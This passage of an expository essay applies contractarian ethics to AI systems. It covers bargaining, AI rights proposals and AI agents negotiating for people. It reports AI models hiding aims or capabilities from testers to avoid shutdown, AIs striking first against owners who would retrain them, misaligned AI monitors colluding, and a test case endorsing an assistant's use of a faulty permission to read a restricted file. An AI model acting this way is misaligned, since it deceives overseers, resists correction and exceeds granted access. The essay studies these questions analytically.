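The fourth row is a strength of contractarian theories. Southwood requires a moral theory to allow people some room for their own lives, and Hogan illustrates this with someone who watches a basketball game when he could be helping at a food shelter. Contractarians can easily allow this, because nobody would accept terms that required endless sacrifice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Hampton agreed with Gauthier that moral norms must appeal to each person's self-interest, as a limit on how far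 others can exploit them.

The last three rows fit badly because they concern people who can't withhold anything that the other side wants. These people also most need morality, since the other side's self-interest gives them so little protection.

This counts heavily against the claim about what moral words refer to. If lakes had turned out to contain H₂O and rivers something else, chemists would not have concluded that water is H₂O. A contractarian could defend only a narrower claim about fairness among people roughly equal in power, but the example of the poor relation's dinner suggests that even this would leave out much of what people call fair.

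Gauthier's proposal for replacement is still tenable, but it will appeal only to people who are more confident in a theory built on self-interest than in the duties in the last three rows.

Binmore's claim depends on whether the realists and Kantians are wrong. If they are, the only duties are those that people's arrangements create. But many people believe in other duties and regard them as central to morality, so one could conclude that morality as they understand it does not exist, and that Binmore is describing cooperation.

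## AI systems as parties to a bargain with humans

Little in these theories requires the parties to be human. A utility represents only how strongly an agent prefers an outcome, so an AI system can have utilities if it chooses consistently enough for others to describe it as pursuing aims. Mohseni (2026) uses this behavioural test in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* and takes no view on whether AI systems have experiences. Humans and an AI system would have nothing to bargain about if their aims matched perfectly, but a system's aims may differ from those its developers intended, in which case researchers call it misaligned.

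A bargain with an AI system can last only if both sides gain from trade and neither can simply take what it wants. Each side also needs some idea of what the other intends, and they must deal with each other long enough for either to punish the other for cheating.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) sort AI systems by power. Humans can reliably control a low-power system whatever its goals, while a high-power system could reliably overpower humanity. A moderate-power system is roughly as capable as humans and has some chance of escaping their control, but open conflict would be dangerous for it. Self-interested humans have reason to bargain only with moderate-power systems, because they can take what they want from a low-power system, as people could from Hume's weaker creatures, and a high-power system could take what it wants from them.

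### Programs that read each other

Gauthier's constrained maximizers need to recognize each other, which is easier to arrange for computer programs than for people. In *Artificial Morality* (1992), the Canadian philosopher Peter Danielson programmed such agents to play single Prisoner's Dilemmas. Philipps (1994), in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, explains that each agent knew the other's strategy before it chose. Danielson's strategies included these:

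- An unconditional cooperator cooperates with everyone.
- A defector cooperates with nobody.
- A conditional cooperator, which is Gauthier's constrained maximizer, cooperates with anyone who will cooperate with it.
- A reciprocal cooperator, which Danielson introduced, cooperates only with agents whose cooperation depends on its own.

With the payoffs from Binmore's version of the game, the agent named on the left gets the following:

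| | Meets unconditional cooperator | Meets conditional cooperator | Meets reciprocal cooperator | Meets defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Conditional cooperator** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Reciprocal cooperator** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Defector** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The reciprocal cooperator never does worse than Gauthier's agent, and does better when it meets someone who would cooperate regardless. Gauthier called the reciprocal cooperator a "moral monster". Danielson replied that conditional cooperators indirectly support defectors. In a population of conditional and unconditional cooperators, everyone gets a payoff of 2, so unconditional cooperators may become common by chance. Once unconditional cooperators make up more than half the population, a lone defector averages more than 2 and defectors spread. Reciprocal cooperators prevent this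 by driving out the unconditional cooperators that defectors exploit.

Philipps compares this with a farmer who kills the rabbits in his fields so that the foxes will starve, and thinks that a state that followed such a rule would have given up being moral. An AI system that reasoned like a reciprocal cooperator would keep its agreements with people who could withdraw their cooperation, and cheat people who would have helped it anyway.

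No strategy is best against every population. In *Modeling Rationality, Morality and Evolution*, Orr describes later work in which Danielson let strategies borrow parts of other successful strategies instead of simply dying out when they did badly.

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz gave a simpler account of how programs that see each other's code can cooperate. Suppose Adam and Eve each submit a program to play a single Prisoner's Dilemma for them, and each program can read the other's text. Each program cooperates if the other's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The two programs match, so they cooperate and each player gets 2. If Eve submits anything else, Adam's program defects and she gets at most 1. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium. Because the programs compare texts and don't have to predict anything, they avoid the circle in which each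 waits for the other to cooperate.

This program is fragile, since one extra space in Eve's copy would end cooperation. Letting programs read each other's code also doesn't settle the terms of cooperation. Tennenholtz proved that such programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what they could secure alone. This matches the folk theorem's result but doesn't require repeated play. For example, both programs might use a shared random number to let Adam defect against a cooperating Eve one time in three, as he did in the repeated game, and Eve would still lose by submitting a different program.

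Transparency can also help a player who makes threats. Philipps discusses the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If neither swerves, both get their worst outcome. Promises help players cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but in Chicken a credible threat works better, and the most successful players give way to tough opponents and push soft ones. A program that could show its code could prove that it would never swerve, and the other driver's best choice would then be to swerve. Salib and Goldstein allow that relations between humans and AI systems might take the form of Chicken, though they model them as a Prisoner's Dilemma.

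### Reading the AI systems that exist

Danielson's agents had short, explicit rules, whereas the behaviour of a current AI system depends on billions of numbers set by training. Its developers can inspect all of them and still not know what the system will do. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which AI models concealed their aims from their testers. They also mention CICERO, which plays the strategy game Diplomacy better than the average human, partly by making alliances and then breaking them.

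Humans can test an AI system in a way they can't test each other, by running copies of it through thousands of staged situations. But this is much less useful if the system behaves well only during tests. AI systems are at best translucent, and humans may not read them accurately enough for Gauthier's argument to apply.

Humans can also give AI systems a reason to hide their abilities. Mohseni considers what happens if humans would halt any system they knew to be highly capable. Suppose that continuing to run is worth 10 to the system and that tests would detect hidden abilities 30 per cent of the time. The system can then expect to gain 7 by hiding its abilities, so it will hide them if doing so reduces its payoff by less than 7. An AI that cared about humans would have the same incentive if it also valued continuing to run, so hiding its abilities would not show that it was misaligned.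 Mohseni therefore advises against deciding whether to halt a system based only on its capability.

The AI also has to be able to predict humans. A company's new managers may not keep their predecessors' promises, and a later government can repeal a law. Under current law, as Salib and Goldstein describe it, an AI cannot make an enforceable contract, and its owner may keep whatever it earns and delete it. So even an AI that knew its owner's intentions were sincere would have little reason to rely on them.

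### Rights that would make peace pay

Salib and Goldstein think this legal position gives both sides a reason to strike first. An owner gains by deleting or retraining a misaligned system, because the system uses computing power for aims the owner doesn't share. The system can foresee this and has reason to disable its owner and anyone who would help the owner. In Salib and Goldstein's model below, the AI's payoff is listed first, and "attack" by humans includes shutting the system down or retraining it.

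| | Humans attack | Humans leave it alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Humans and the AI are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both attack. An agreement not to attack wouldn't help, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. Legal penalties wouldn't deter an AI that already expects humans to delete it.

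Humans might instead give AI systems basic protections, such as a right not to be deleted. In Salib and Goldstein's model, humans could still make a protected AI work mostly for them, which would give humans 3,500 and the AI 1,500. The AI would obey, since fighting would give it only 1,000. But this peace depends on the exact payoffs. Humans need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone, and the AI needs more than 1,000 to obey. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division could satisfy both. The protections would also burden only humans, so the AI could expect humans to withdraw them later.

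Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies can. An AI might invent a vaccine in return for computing time that it could use as it liked. Each such exchange is small enough for a court to enforce, and both sides gain from it. If an exchange is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 exchanges are worth 5,001, which is more than either could get by attacking. The game then looks like this:

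| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI trades** | 0, 5,000 | more than 5,000 each |

Each side now does best to trade if the other trades and to attack if the other attacks, which makes the game a stag hunt, as Salib and Goldstein say. The more trade is worth, the less trust it requires. If the total is 5,500 each, a side should trade only if it thinks the other is at least two thirds likely to trade. If the total is 10,000 each, one chance in six is enough. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting the rights would itself help by signalling that humans intend to trade.

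The calculation assumes that both sides value distant exchanges as much as present ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed. But if each exchange counts for less than 99.94 per cent as much as the one before, the total never reaches the 5,000 gained by attacking, however long trade continues. The model also gives an attacker 5,000 in total whenever it attacks. A real attacker would keep what it had already earned, so at every point the trade still to come would have to be worth more than an attack. The wealth that trade creates would also make attacking more tempting. Salib and Goldstein could answer that the gains from trade with advanced AI would be far larger than 3 per exchange, which may be true, but their conclusion depends on it.

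They also cite evidence that trade promotes peace among humans. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomized trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This is encouraging, but the people in both cases had similar abilities and could expect to go on needing each other.

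Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems rights to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private, because a sudden or hidden gain in power could upset the balance. They would also make the rights they do grant conditional on AI systems not using wealth to become more dangerous to humans. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes stronger property rights, under which an AI would inalienably own its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the computing power it needs to exist. Humans would extend rights gradually as both sides showed they could be trusted. Such ownership would improve the AI's disagreement point, because nobody could lawfully threaten to delete it, but humans would lose much of their leverage.

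### Whether rights remove the reason to cheat

Barnett (2024) argues in *Consider granting AIs freedom* that an AI without rights has to hide its aims, because revealing them could lead its owner to modify it or shut it down. With rights, it could pursue them openly. Barnett imagines an AI of roughly human ability that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. If this AI could own property, it would do better to earn money and buy paperclips than to steal, because humans might deactivate it for stealing and it would then make no more.

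In reply, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, compared this to ending burglary by giving burglars the money. A misaligned AI could make more paperclips with property than without it, but it might make even more by also secretly breaking the law. In Byrnes's example, an AI could double its wealth by releasing a deadly disease, with a 40 per cent chance of getting caught. Even if it lost everything when caught, it would on average end up with 1.2 times its starting wealth.

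Barnett answered that humans with very different aims mostly live in peace because their institutions make peace worthwhile, and that suitable laws could do the same for most AI systems. Byrnes thinks Barnett underestimates how strongly people want to fit in with those around them, a desire AI systems may lack entirely.

Byrnes's AI poses the problem of Hobbes's Foole, who sees no reason to keep an agreement when breaking it would benefit him. Rights alone do not solve this problem. They give an AI something to lose, which improves on a law under which it expects deletion whatever it does, but they cannot deter cheating that nobody would detect. Barnett accepts that humans should combine rights with controls on AI systems, and the proposal is more defensible in this form.

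### When AI systems no longer need humans

Trade can continue even if AI systems become better than humans at everything. Suppose an AI can spend an hour of computing either on research worth $1,000 or on a repair that a person would do for $50. It should pay the person and do the research, even if it would do the repair better. Salib and Goldstein use this principle, which economists call comparative advantage, to argue that humans could remain useful trading partners for a long time.

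The principle of comparative advantage assumes that the worker is available to hire. According to Mohseni, the economics writer Noah Smith, who also relies on the principle, notes an exception: if energy can be turned into computing, starving humans to make more AI might be profitable. In the example, if the resources that keep the worker alive during the repair could run two more hours of computing, the AI could take them, make the repair itself and do research worth 2,000 dollars instead of 1,000.

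Mohseni states the condition more generally. Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, so that in Mohseni's model humans need a fifth of all resources to live as well as they did before AI. An AI that doesn't care about humans will give up at most the share of its output that depends on their cooperation. If that share is 30 per cent, a deal that leaves humans better off than before is possible, as long as a fifth of the resources is also enough to keep their work and institutions going. If it is 10 per cent, no such deal is possible. Making the AI more productive doesn't change this if the share stays the same, because its output rises in the same proportion with or without human help.

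Humans might also get better terms if they can damage what the AI produces. But if they can destroy only 20 units however much it produces, the threat shrinks from 20 per cent of its output to 2 per cent when output grows from 100 units to 1,000.

Humans might get bad terms even from a peace that they and an AI both prefer to war. Salib and Goldstein describe a war that would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and that each side would have an even chance of winning. Each side could expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave them more than that. If the AI instead had a 90 per cent chance of winning, it could expect 72 per cent from fighting and humans only 8 per cent. Peace would still be better for both, but humans might have to settle for little more than 8 per cent, which could leave them much worse off than they were before AI.

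A system that expects to become stronger also cannot easily make a credible promise to keep today's terms. Humans who foresee this may halt its development, even if both sides would have gained from continuing on those terms. The promise would be credible if humans could read the system's future behaviour in its code, as Tennenholtz's programs can read each other's. If they could not, they would have to design an enforcement mechanism that a more capable system could not later get around. Mohseni recommends building such mechanisms while humans still have leverage, since any later attempt would mean bargaining with a stronger party.

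Barnett reasonably objects to this pessimism, arguing that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni accepts this for an AI that can get everything it wants without taking anything from humans. But an AI with open-ended aims could use humans' land and energy, and it might get them without violence by outbidding humans. The number of American horses and mules similarly fell steeply once farmers had tractors, though nobody waged war on them.

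Salib and Goldstein agree that their argument does not cover an AI that could defeat humanity while losing almost nothing and had no use for human labour. They disagree with Mohseni mainly about how soon such systems might exist and how good a deal humans could expect until then.

Mohseni concludes that once an AI no longer needs or fears humans, humans can stay as well off as before only if the AI cares about them. In an example where humans need a fifth of all resources, the AI must give human welfare at least 24 per cent of the weight in its decisions when its output per unit of resources is 1. The minimum rises to 76 per cent when output per unit is 10 and 97 per cent when it is 100. The exact figures depend on how one measures the two sides' payoffs, and the required weight need not approach 100 per cent if there is a limit to how much the AI wants.

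### What the three theories imply as power shifts

Gauthier's proviso would protect humans well if AI systems followed it. It compares how others fare with how they would have fared in the agent's absence, which for humans means the world before AI. Mohseni uses the same standard. An AI that respected the proviso could not improve its terms by first seizing what humans owned. But an AI that needed nothing from humans would stand to them as Big stands to Little, and would have no reason to accept the proviso.

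Gauthier's theory therefore does not justify predicting that AI systems will become cooperative liberals once they are intelligent enough. Greater intelligence might help a system keep agreements that benefit it, but would also help it recognize when an agreement no longer does. Gauthier's account of how people grow fond of those they cooperate with relies on human psychology, which an AI may not share.

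The proviso also gives AI systems little protection while humans are stronger. Without humans, a system would never have existed, so an owner who works it without pay arguably leaves it no worse off than it would have been without the owner. Gauthier faced the same problem with a slave who would otherwise be alone on an island. Mohseni avoids it by asking how much an existing AI could produce without human help, rather than whether it would have existed without humans.

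In Binmore's theory, people's ideas of fairness follow shifts in power. He expects custom to lag behind some changes, which can protect the weaker side for a time, but this lag would not protect humans against an AI that learned to produce without them. Suppose humans and an AI produce 100 units together and nothing apart, and their social indices are equal, so the fair split is 50 each. If the AI later becomes able to produce 80 alone, only 20 units count as gains from cooperation, and the fair split immediately becomes 90 for the AI and 10 for humans. Humans who had learned Binmore's egalitarian rule might regard this result as fair.

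Skyrms's models suggest that the outcome may depend on which kinds of AI systems are common at the start. Mohseni gives an example in which AI systems spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Suppose aligned systems leave 20 per cent of their resources to humans and misaligned ones leave nothing. Monitors catch misaligned systems half the time and confiscate 80 per cent of the resources of those they catch. Misaligned systems then lose 40 per cent on average, while aligned ones give up only 20 per cent, so the misaligned systems die out.

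But suppose the monitors are themselves AI systems from the same population, and misaligned monitors never report anyone. If half the systems are misaligned, the chance of detection falls from 50 to 25 per cent and the average loss to 20 per cent, so neither type has an advantage. Misaligned systems die out if they start as less than half of the population and take over if they start as more than half, so the boundary between the two basins of attraction is at one half. Mohseni recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch, which would remove the boundary.

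### Standing for systems that can bargain

On a contractarian view, an AI system has standing, meaning that others can have duties to it, if they gain from its cooperation and it can withhold that cooperation. Whether it feels anything makes no difference. Gauthier's theory could give people duties to a system that feels nothing but runs a shipping business and can refuse to deal with anyone who cheats it. The theory could also give them no duties to a system that can suffer but exists only for a few minutes as a copy in an experiment, with no way to refuse, retaliate or remember.

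As with the homeless man in the alley, pain counts in Gauthier's theory only through the terms the sufferer would accept, and nobody needs to make terms with the copy. Hume could say that people should treat the copy humanely, but he would not call this a duty of justice.

Salib and Goldstein see practical advantages in deciding which rights AI systems should have without considering whether they can feel. Philosophers disagree about whether a being must feel pleasure and pain to matter morally, and scientists disagree about what produces consciousness, but anyone can observe how a system behaves. Humans have also done little for farm animals, although many of them can suffer, so rights that benefit humans too may be easier to win and more likely to last. Salib and Goldstein add that if AI systems do have welfare, the freedom to make contracts would let them pursue it in their own way.

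These are good arguments for giving rights to systems that can bargain, but they do not help the copy in the experiment, which has nothing to offer and no time to bargain. If it suffers, it needs something like a law against cruelty. Such a law would be hard to apply while nobody knows which systems suffer, but a rule based only on bargaining ability would exclude the copy even if scientists found that it suffers.

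*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) also sets consciousness aside, but it doesn't make standing depend on bargaining. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a community confers, often to solve a practical problem. The community can separate the parts, for example by letting an AI make contracts but not vote.

They model an AI's responsibilities on maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for damage when the owner is out of reach. A court might likewise seize the funds of an AI that kept running after its owner died by earning enough to pay for its own computing. This would fit Binmore's theory, because it makes the AI easier to punish without requiring any inner commitment from it.

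On rights, Leibo and colleagues cite the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which became a legal person in 2017. The law recognizes it as an ancestor of the local Māori people, who have a duty to care for it. The river cannot bargain or suffer, so it would have no standing of its own in a contractarian agreement. Leibo and colleagues imagine that people might come to feel a similar duty towards an AI that had taught their children and kept their community's history for generations.

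This account can cover many more beings than mutual advantage can, including the copy in the experiment if a community chose to protect it. But it leaves that choice entirely to the community, and Leibo and colleagues deny that any fact about what an AI really is could show the community to be wrong. The copy would therefore be in much the same position as Bob's dog Rosko, who has moral standing only because someone with bargaining power wants him to have it.

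## AI systems that bargain or decide on people's behalf

An AI system can take part in a bargain without having a stake in it. A company's system may negotiate with suppliers, and a hospital's may decide which of two patients gets an appointment that both want. The relevant bargain is then among the people whose interests the system handles. Some researchers propose that such systems should do what those people would agree to. Others ask whether people could use AI to commit themselves to cooperating.

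### Norms that the affected people would accept

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act reliably according to human values. Its usual methods treat those values as preferences that a single number can represent, much as game theorists treat utility. When a system serves many people, developers typically combine everyone's preferences and train the system to satisfy the total.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object that adding up people's preferences may not be a reliable guide to what is acceptable. For example, if nine colleagues would each enjoy reading the tenth's private messages, their combined preference might outweigh the tenth's objection. Adding up preferences also rewards people who exaggerate theirs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each system should instead follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a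 good assistant, and that all relevant stakeholders should negotiate and agree on these standards. No system would then have to serve the preferences of humanity as a whole.

The standards should "promote mutual benefit and limit harm" among people whose values differ. Everyone with a relevant interest has a say, which is more demanding than Gauthier's bargain, where people have a say only if others gain from cooperating with them. But a system that makes thousands of decisions a day cannot consult everyone about each one.

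### Simulating the bargain

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI system should approximate the decision that the affected people would reach if they could negotiate with full information and unlimited time. "Resource-rational" means making good use of limited time and computing power, so the system should put in more effort when a better answer justifies the extra time and computing power. The proposal builds on a theory of human moral judgement from *Resource-rational contractualism* (Levine, Chater and colleagues, 2024).

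Having real people negotiate, as in a citizens' assembly, takes the most resources. Simulating the negotiation by working out what each person would consent to takes fewer. Following a rule takes the fewest, and the rule can stand in for what people would usually agree to. Suppose a town bans noise after 10 p.m., but everyone within earshot of a New Year's Eve party has consented to the noise. A system that understood the purpose of the ban could recognize that an exception is justified.

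Levine and colleagues call their ideal contractualist, but they define a contract much as Gauthier does, and they cite both him and Binmore. Self-interested agents join without being deceived, manipulated or coerced, because each expects to do better than their best outside option. In the formal version, mutual benefit is the product of everyone's gains, as in Nash's rule. The system picks the method with the highest expected product after subtracting a penalty for the resources it uses.

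Subtracting computing costs from the product of people's gains can make the system's choice depend on the units used to measure utility. Suppose that following a rule would give Adam a gain of 1 and Eve a gain of 2, while simulating a bargain would give them 2 each but add 3 to the computing cost. The product rises only from 2 to 4, so the system should follow the rule. If we measure Adam's utility in units a tenth the size, the products become 20 and 40, and the system should simulate the bargain, although the situation has not changed. Nash's rule on its own does not have this problem. Levine and colleagues present their formula as only one option, but any replacement would also have to put people's gains and computing costs on a common scale.

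### Testing simulated bargains

Levine and colleagues tried the approach on the language models DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They first developed their instructions on 130 stories about a man called Hank. In one, a stranger offers Hank a million dollars to replace a flower in his absent neighbour's flowerbed with a plastic one. The main test used 240 stories in which an AI agent could break a rule. In the 120 hard cases, breaking the rule would do little harm and a lot of good, and they counted breaking it as correct. In the 120 easy cases, breaking the rule would do more harm for a smaller benefit, and they counted keeping it as correct.

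| Instructions to the model | Accuracy on easy cases | Accuracy on hard cases | Length of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Just answer yes or no** | Nearly perfect | Noticeably lower | Shortest |
| **Apply the most obvious rules** | Nearly perfect | Low | Short |
| **Simulate a bargain** | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect | Longest |
| **Choose between rules and a bargain, then use one** | Nearly perfect | High | In between |

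Models that chose their own method tended to use rules in easy cases and bargaining in hard ones. This helped the smallest model, o4-mini, the most.

The results show that models can follow the method, but not that the method leads to good decisions. The researchers decided which answers were correct by asking what would benefit everyone, and the bargaining instructions told the models to look for the same thing. In one hard case, an AI research assistant could exploit a faulty permission setting to read a file in an unreachable colleague's restricted folder. The data would help the assistant's director and his or her group win a million-dollar grant. The answer marked correct was to use the data, although the story includes no benefit to the colleague. Many people would want the assistant to leave the file alone.

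The instructions also told the models to assume that their answer set no precedent, which is unrealistic for a system in wide use. If such a system predicted consent correctly 95 per cent of the time and opened a thousand restricted files, it would open about 50 against their owners' wishes. People would then learn that restricting a file did not protect it. Bargainers choosing a general policy might therefore keep a rule that they would waive for a single file. Levine and colleagues include a method for considering what would happen if everyone acted the same way, but did not test it here.

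### Whose fallback and whose interests

A simulated bargain needs a disagreement point, as a real one does. Hank's neighbour would probably give up a flower for a share of the million dollars, and under Nash's rule he would get about half. But he can ask for this only because the flower is his and he may refuse. If Hank were free to replace it without his agreement, the neighbour would have nothing to sell. The models were instructed to ignore all prior assumptions about rights, but they cannot work out what the neighbour would accept without making some. The story also lets Hank keep all the money, which the neighbour's imagined consent to a half share does not justify.

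The choice of fallback matters most when one side is much weaker. Suppose a system sets the pay for a late shift that is worth 100 dollars to Adam, a manager, and is as bad for Eve, a cleaner, as losing 20 dollars. If Eve can say no and keep her job, Nash's rule splits the 80 dollar gain evenly, so she is paid 60 dollars. If Adam would dismiss her for refusing, leaving her 130 dollars worse off and himself 10 dollars worse off, the same rule gives her no pay. She is still better off than if she had refused. Levine and colleagues exclude agreements that rest on coercion, which would rule out this agreement if a threat of dismissal is coercive. But someone has to decide whether it is, and Adam and Eve's self-interest cannot settle that.

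A simulated negotiation may also favour whoever runs it. Mullen and Bauman (2026), in *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism*, point to research on how egocentrism limits people's ability to imagine negotiations. An AI system that has detailed information about its owner's wishes but must infer everyone else's could make similar mistakes.

Under the bargaining instructions, the model's first step is to list everyone involved. Anyone on the list can then withhold consent, even someone who could not refuse in real life. This would protect Little, who would never agree to let Big burn him. But he is protected because he is on the list, not because he has any bargaining power, so whoever decides which beings to list makes the most important moral decision before the bargaining starts.

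Animals and future people are again the hard cases, since it is difficult to imagine them negotiating. Lloyd objects in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism* that the original theory of human judgement cannot easily explain people's views about either group. Gabriel and Franklin, who also worked on the AI proposal, suggest in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?* that the proposal should centre on impartial deliberation. That could stop Eve's weak position from lowering her pay, but the standard would then be impartiality rather than mutual advantage.

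### How well models reason in Gauthier's terms

A system that simulated Gauthier's bargain would need to reason well about it. *MoReBench* (2025) tests how well language models reason about moral dilemmas, using marking criteria written by specialists in moral philosophy. One part has 30 dilemmas for each of five moral theories. The researchers gave 14 models each dilemma with a definition of the theory, and another model checked which criteria each response met. A perfect response would score 100.

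The definition of Gauthier's theory includes a rough version of his proviso, which Levine and colleagues' instructions lack. The definition does not mention minimax relative concession, so the models did not have to calculate anyone's share. The table shows average scores for the models' written reasoning before answering and for their final answers.

| Theory | Reasoning | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
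| **Kant's ethics of duty** | 65.9 | 77.4 |
| **Bentham's utilitarianism** | 64.8 | 76.0 |
| **Scanlon's contractualism** | 62.6 | 73.1 |
| **Aristotle's virtue ethics** | 58.0 | 73.5 |
| **Gauthier's contractarianism** | 56.7 | 68.8 |

Gauthier's theory came last on both measures, though only just behind Aristotle's on reasoning. Individual models' reasoning scores for it ranged from 27 to 72. The researchers suggest that models do better with Kant and Bentham because academic writing discusses them more, or because of how developers train models. But each theory had its own criteria, and those for Gauthier's may have been harder to meet. The models date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what current ones can do. Even a model with a high score, which would raise the right considerations, might not find fair terms.

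### Handing over the commitment to cooperate

AI might also help people keep their agreements, which was the harder part of Gauthier's project. His constrained maximizers needed a trustworthy character that others could recognize. In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Ao and Wu (2026) model people who can instead hand their choice to an AI that visibly cannot defect.

Suppose people meet at random and play a single Prisoner's Dilemma through AI agents. Some people are selfish, and the others are conditional cooperators, who value mutual cooperation for its own sake. The payoffs are those in Binmore's version of the game, except that mutual cooperation is worth 4 instead of 2 to conditional cooperators. Nobody can tell which type another person is. A conditional cooperator prefers to cooperate only if she thinks the other person is at least 50 per cent likely to do so. If fewer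 than half of the population are conditional cooperators, everyone defects and gets 1.

Now suppose everyone can choose between an ordinary AI, which can cooperate or defect as its user wishes, and what Ao and Wu call a moral AI, which can only cooperate. Each side sees the other's choice of AI before acting. A conditional cooperator with an ordinary AI will cooperate with anyone who has a moral one, because she knows it will cooperate.

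A conditional cooperator who was the first to use a moral AI would get 4 instead of 1 when she met another conditional cooperator, but 0 instead of 1 when she met a selfish person, because he would exploit her. She would gain 3 in the first case and lose 1 in the second, so the moral AI is worth choosing if more than a quarter of the population are conditional cooperators. Selfish people never choose it, because they would lose the chance to exploit others.

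If 40 per cent of the population are conditional cooperators, half of them adopt the moral AI. The rest do equally well without it, because its existing users would cooperate with them anyway. People now cooperate in a population where everyone used to defect, but selfish people gain most, since they get a payoff of 3 whenever they meet a moral AI. Ao and Wu assume that each type spreads or shrinks according to its ordinary payoffs, which exclude the extra value that cooperators place on cooperating.

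| Conditional cooperators in the population | People using moral AI | Average payoff, conditional cooperators | Average payoff, selfish people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| 30% | 7% | 0.96 | 1.13 |
| 25% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Conditional cooperators decline to a quarter of the population. By then nobody wants a moral AI, and everyone defects again. Without the moral AI, everyone would have kept earning 1 and conditional cooperators would have stayed at 40 per cent. This result assumes that preferences follow payoffs. People's values may change far more slowly than the available AI systems, which would give developers time to design a better system.

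Ao and Wu also consider imperfect versions of the moral AI. If people can tell only 80 per cent of the time which AI the other side uses, the commitment is less useful, and demand for the AI disappears once conditional cooperators have fallen to 31 per cent. If the AI is always visible but leaves its user free to defect one time in ten, it becomes more attractive, so people keep using it for longer and conditional cooperators fall to about 24 per cent.

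The moral AI is vulnerable because, unlike Gauthier's constrained maximizers, it cooperates with everyone. Ao and Wu's model comes closest to constrained maximization when people can refuse to deal with someone after seeing which AI that person uses. If refusal gives each side a payoff between 0 and 2, there is an equilibrium in which everyone chooses the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who hasn't. In that equilibrium, everyone gets 2 and selfish people have no advantage.

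In this equilibrium even Hobbes's Foole has a reason to bind himself. Binmore's doubt about whether people can make inner commitments doesn't apply, because the commitment is in the software. But others still have to be able to verify it. Ao and Wu mention a technical standard under which AI agents publish a description of their provider and capabilities, but the description does not certify what an agent will refuse to do. Other equilibria are also possible. If refusing to deal leaves people with less than the 1 they would get from mutual defection, they may keep dealing with everyone, and then selfish people still come out ahead.

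The moral AI is still an external constraint, like Hobbes's sovereign, so the Foole keeps his word only while he cannot secretly switch to an ordinary AI.
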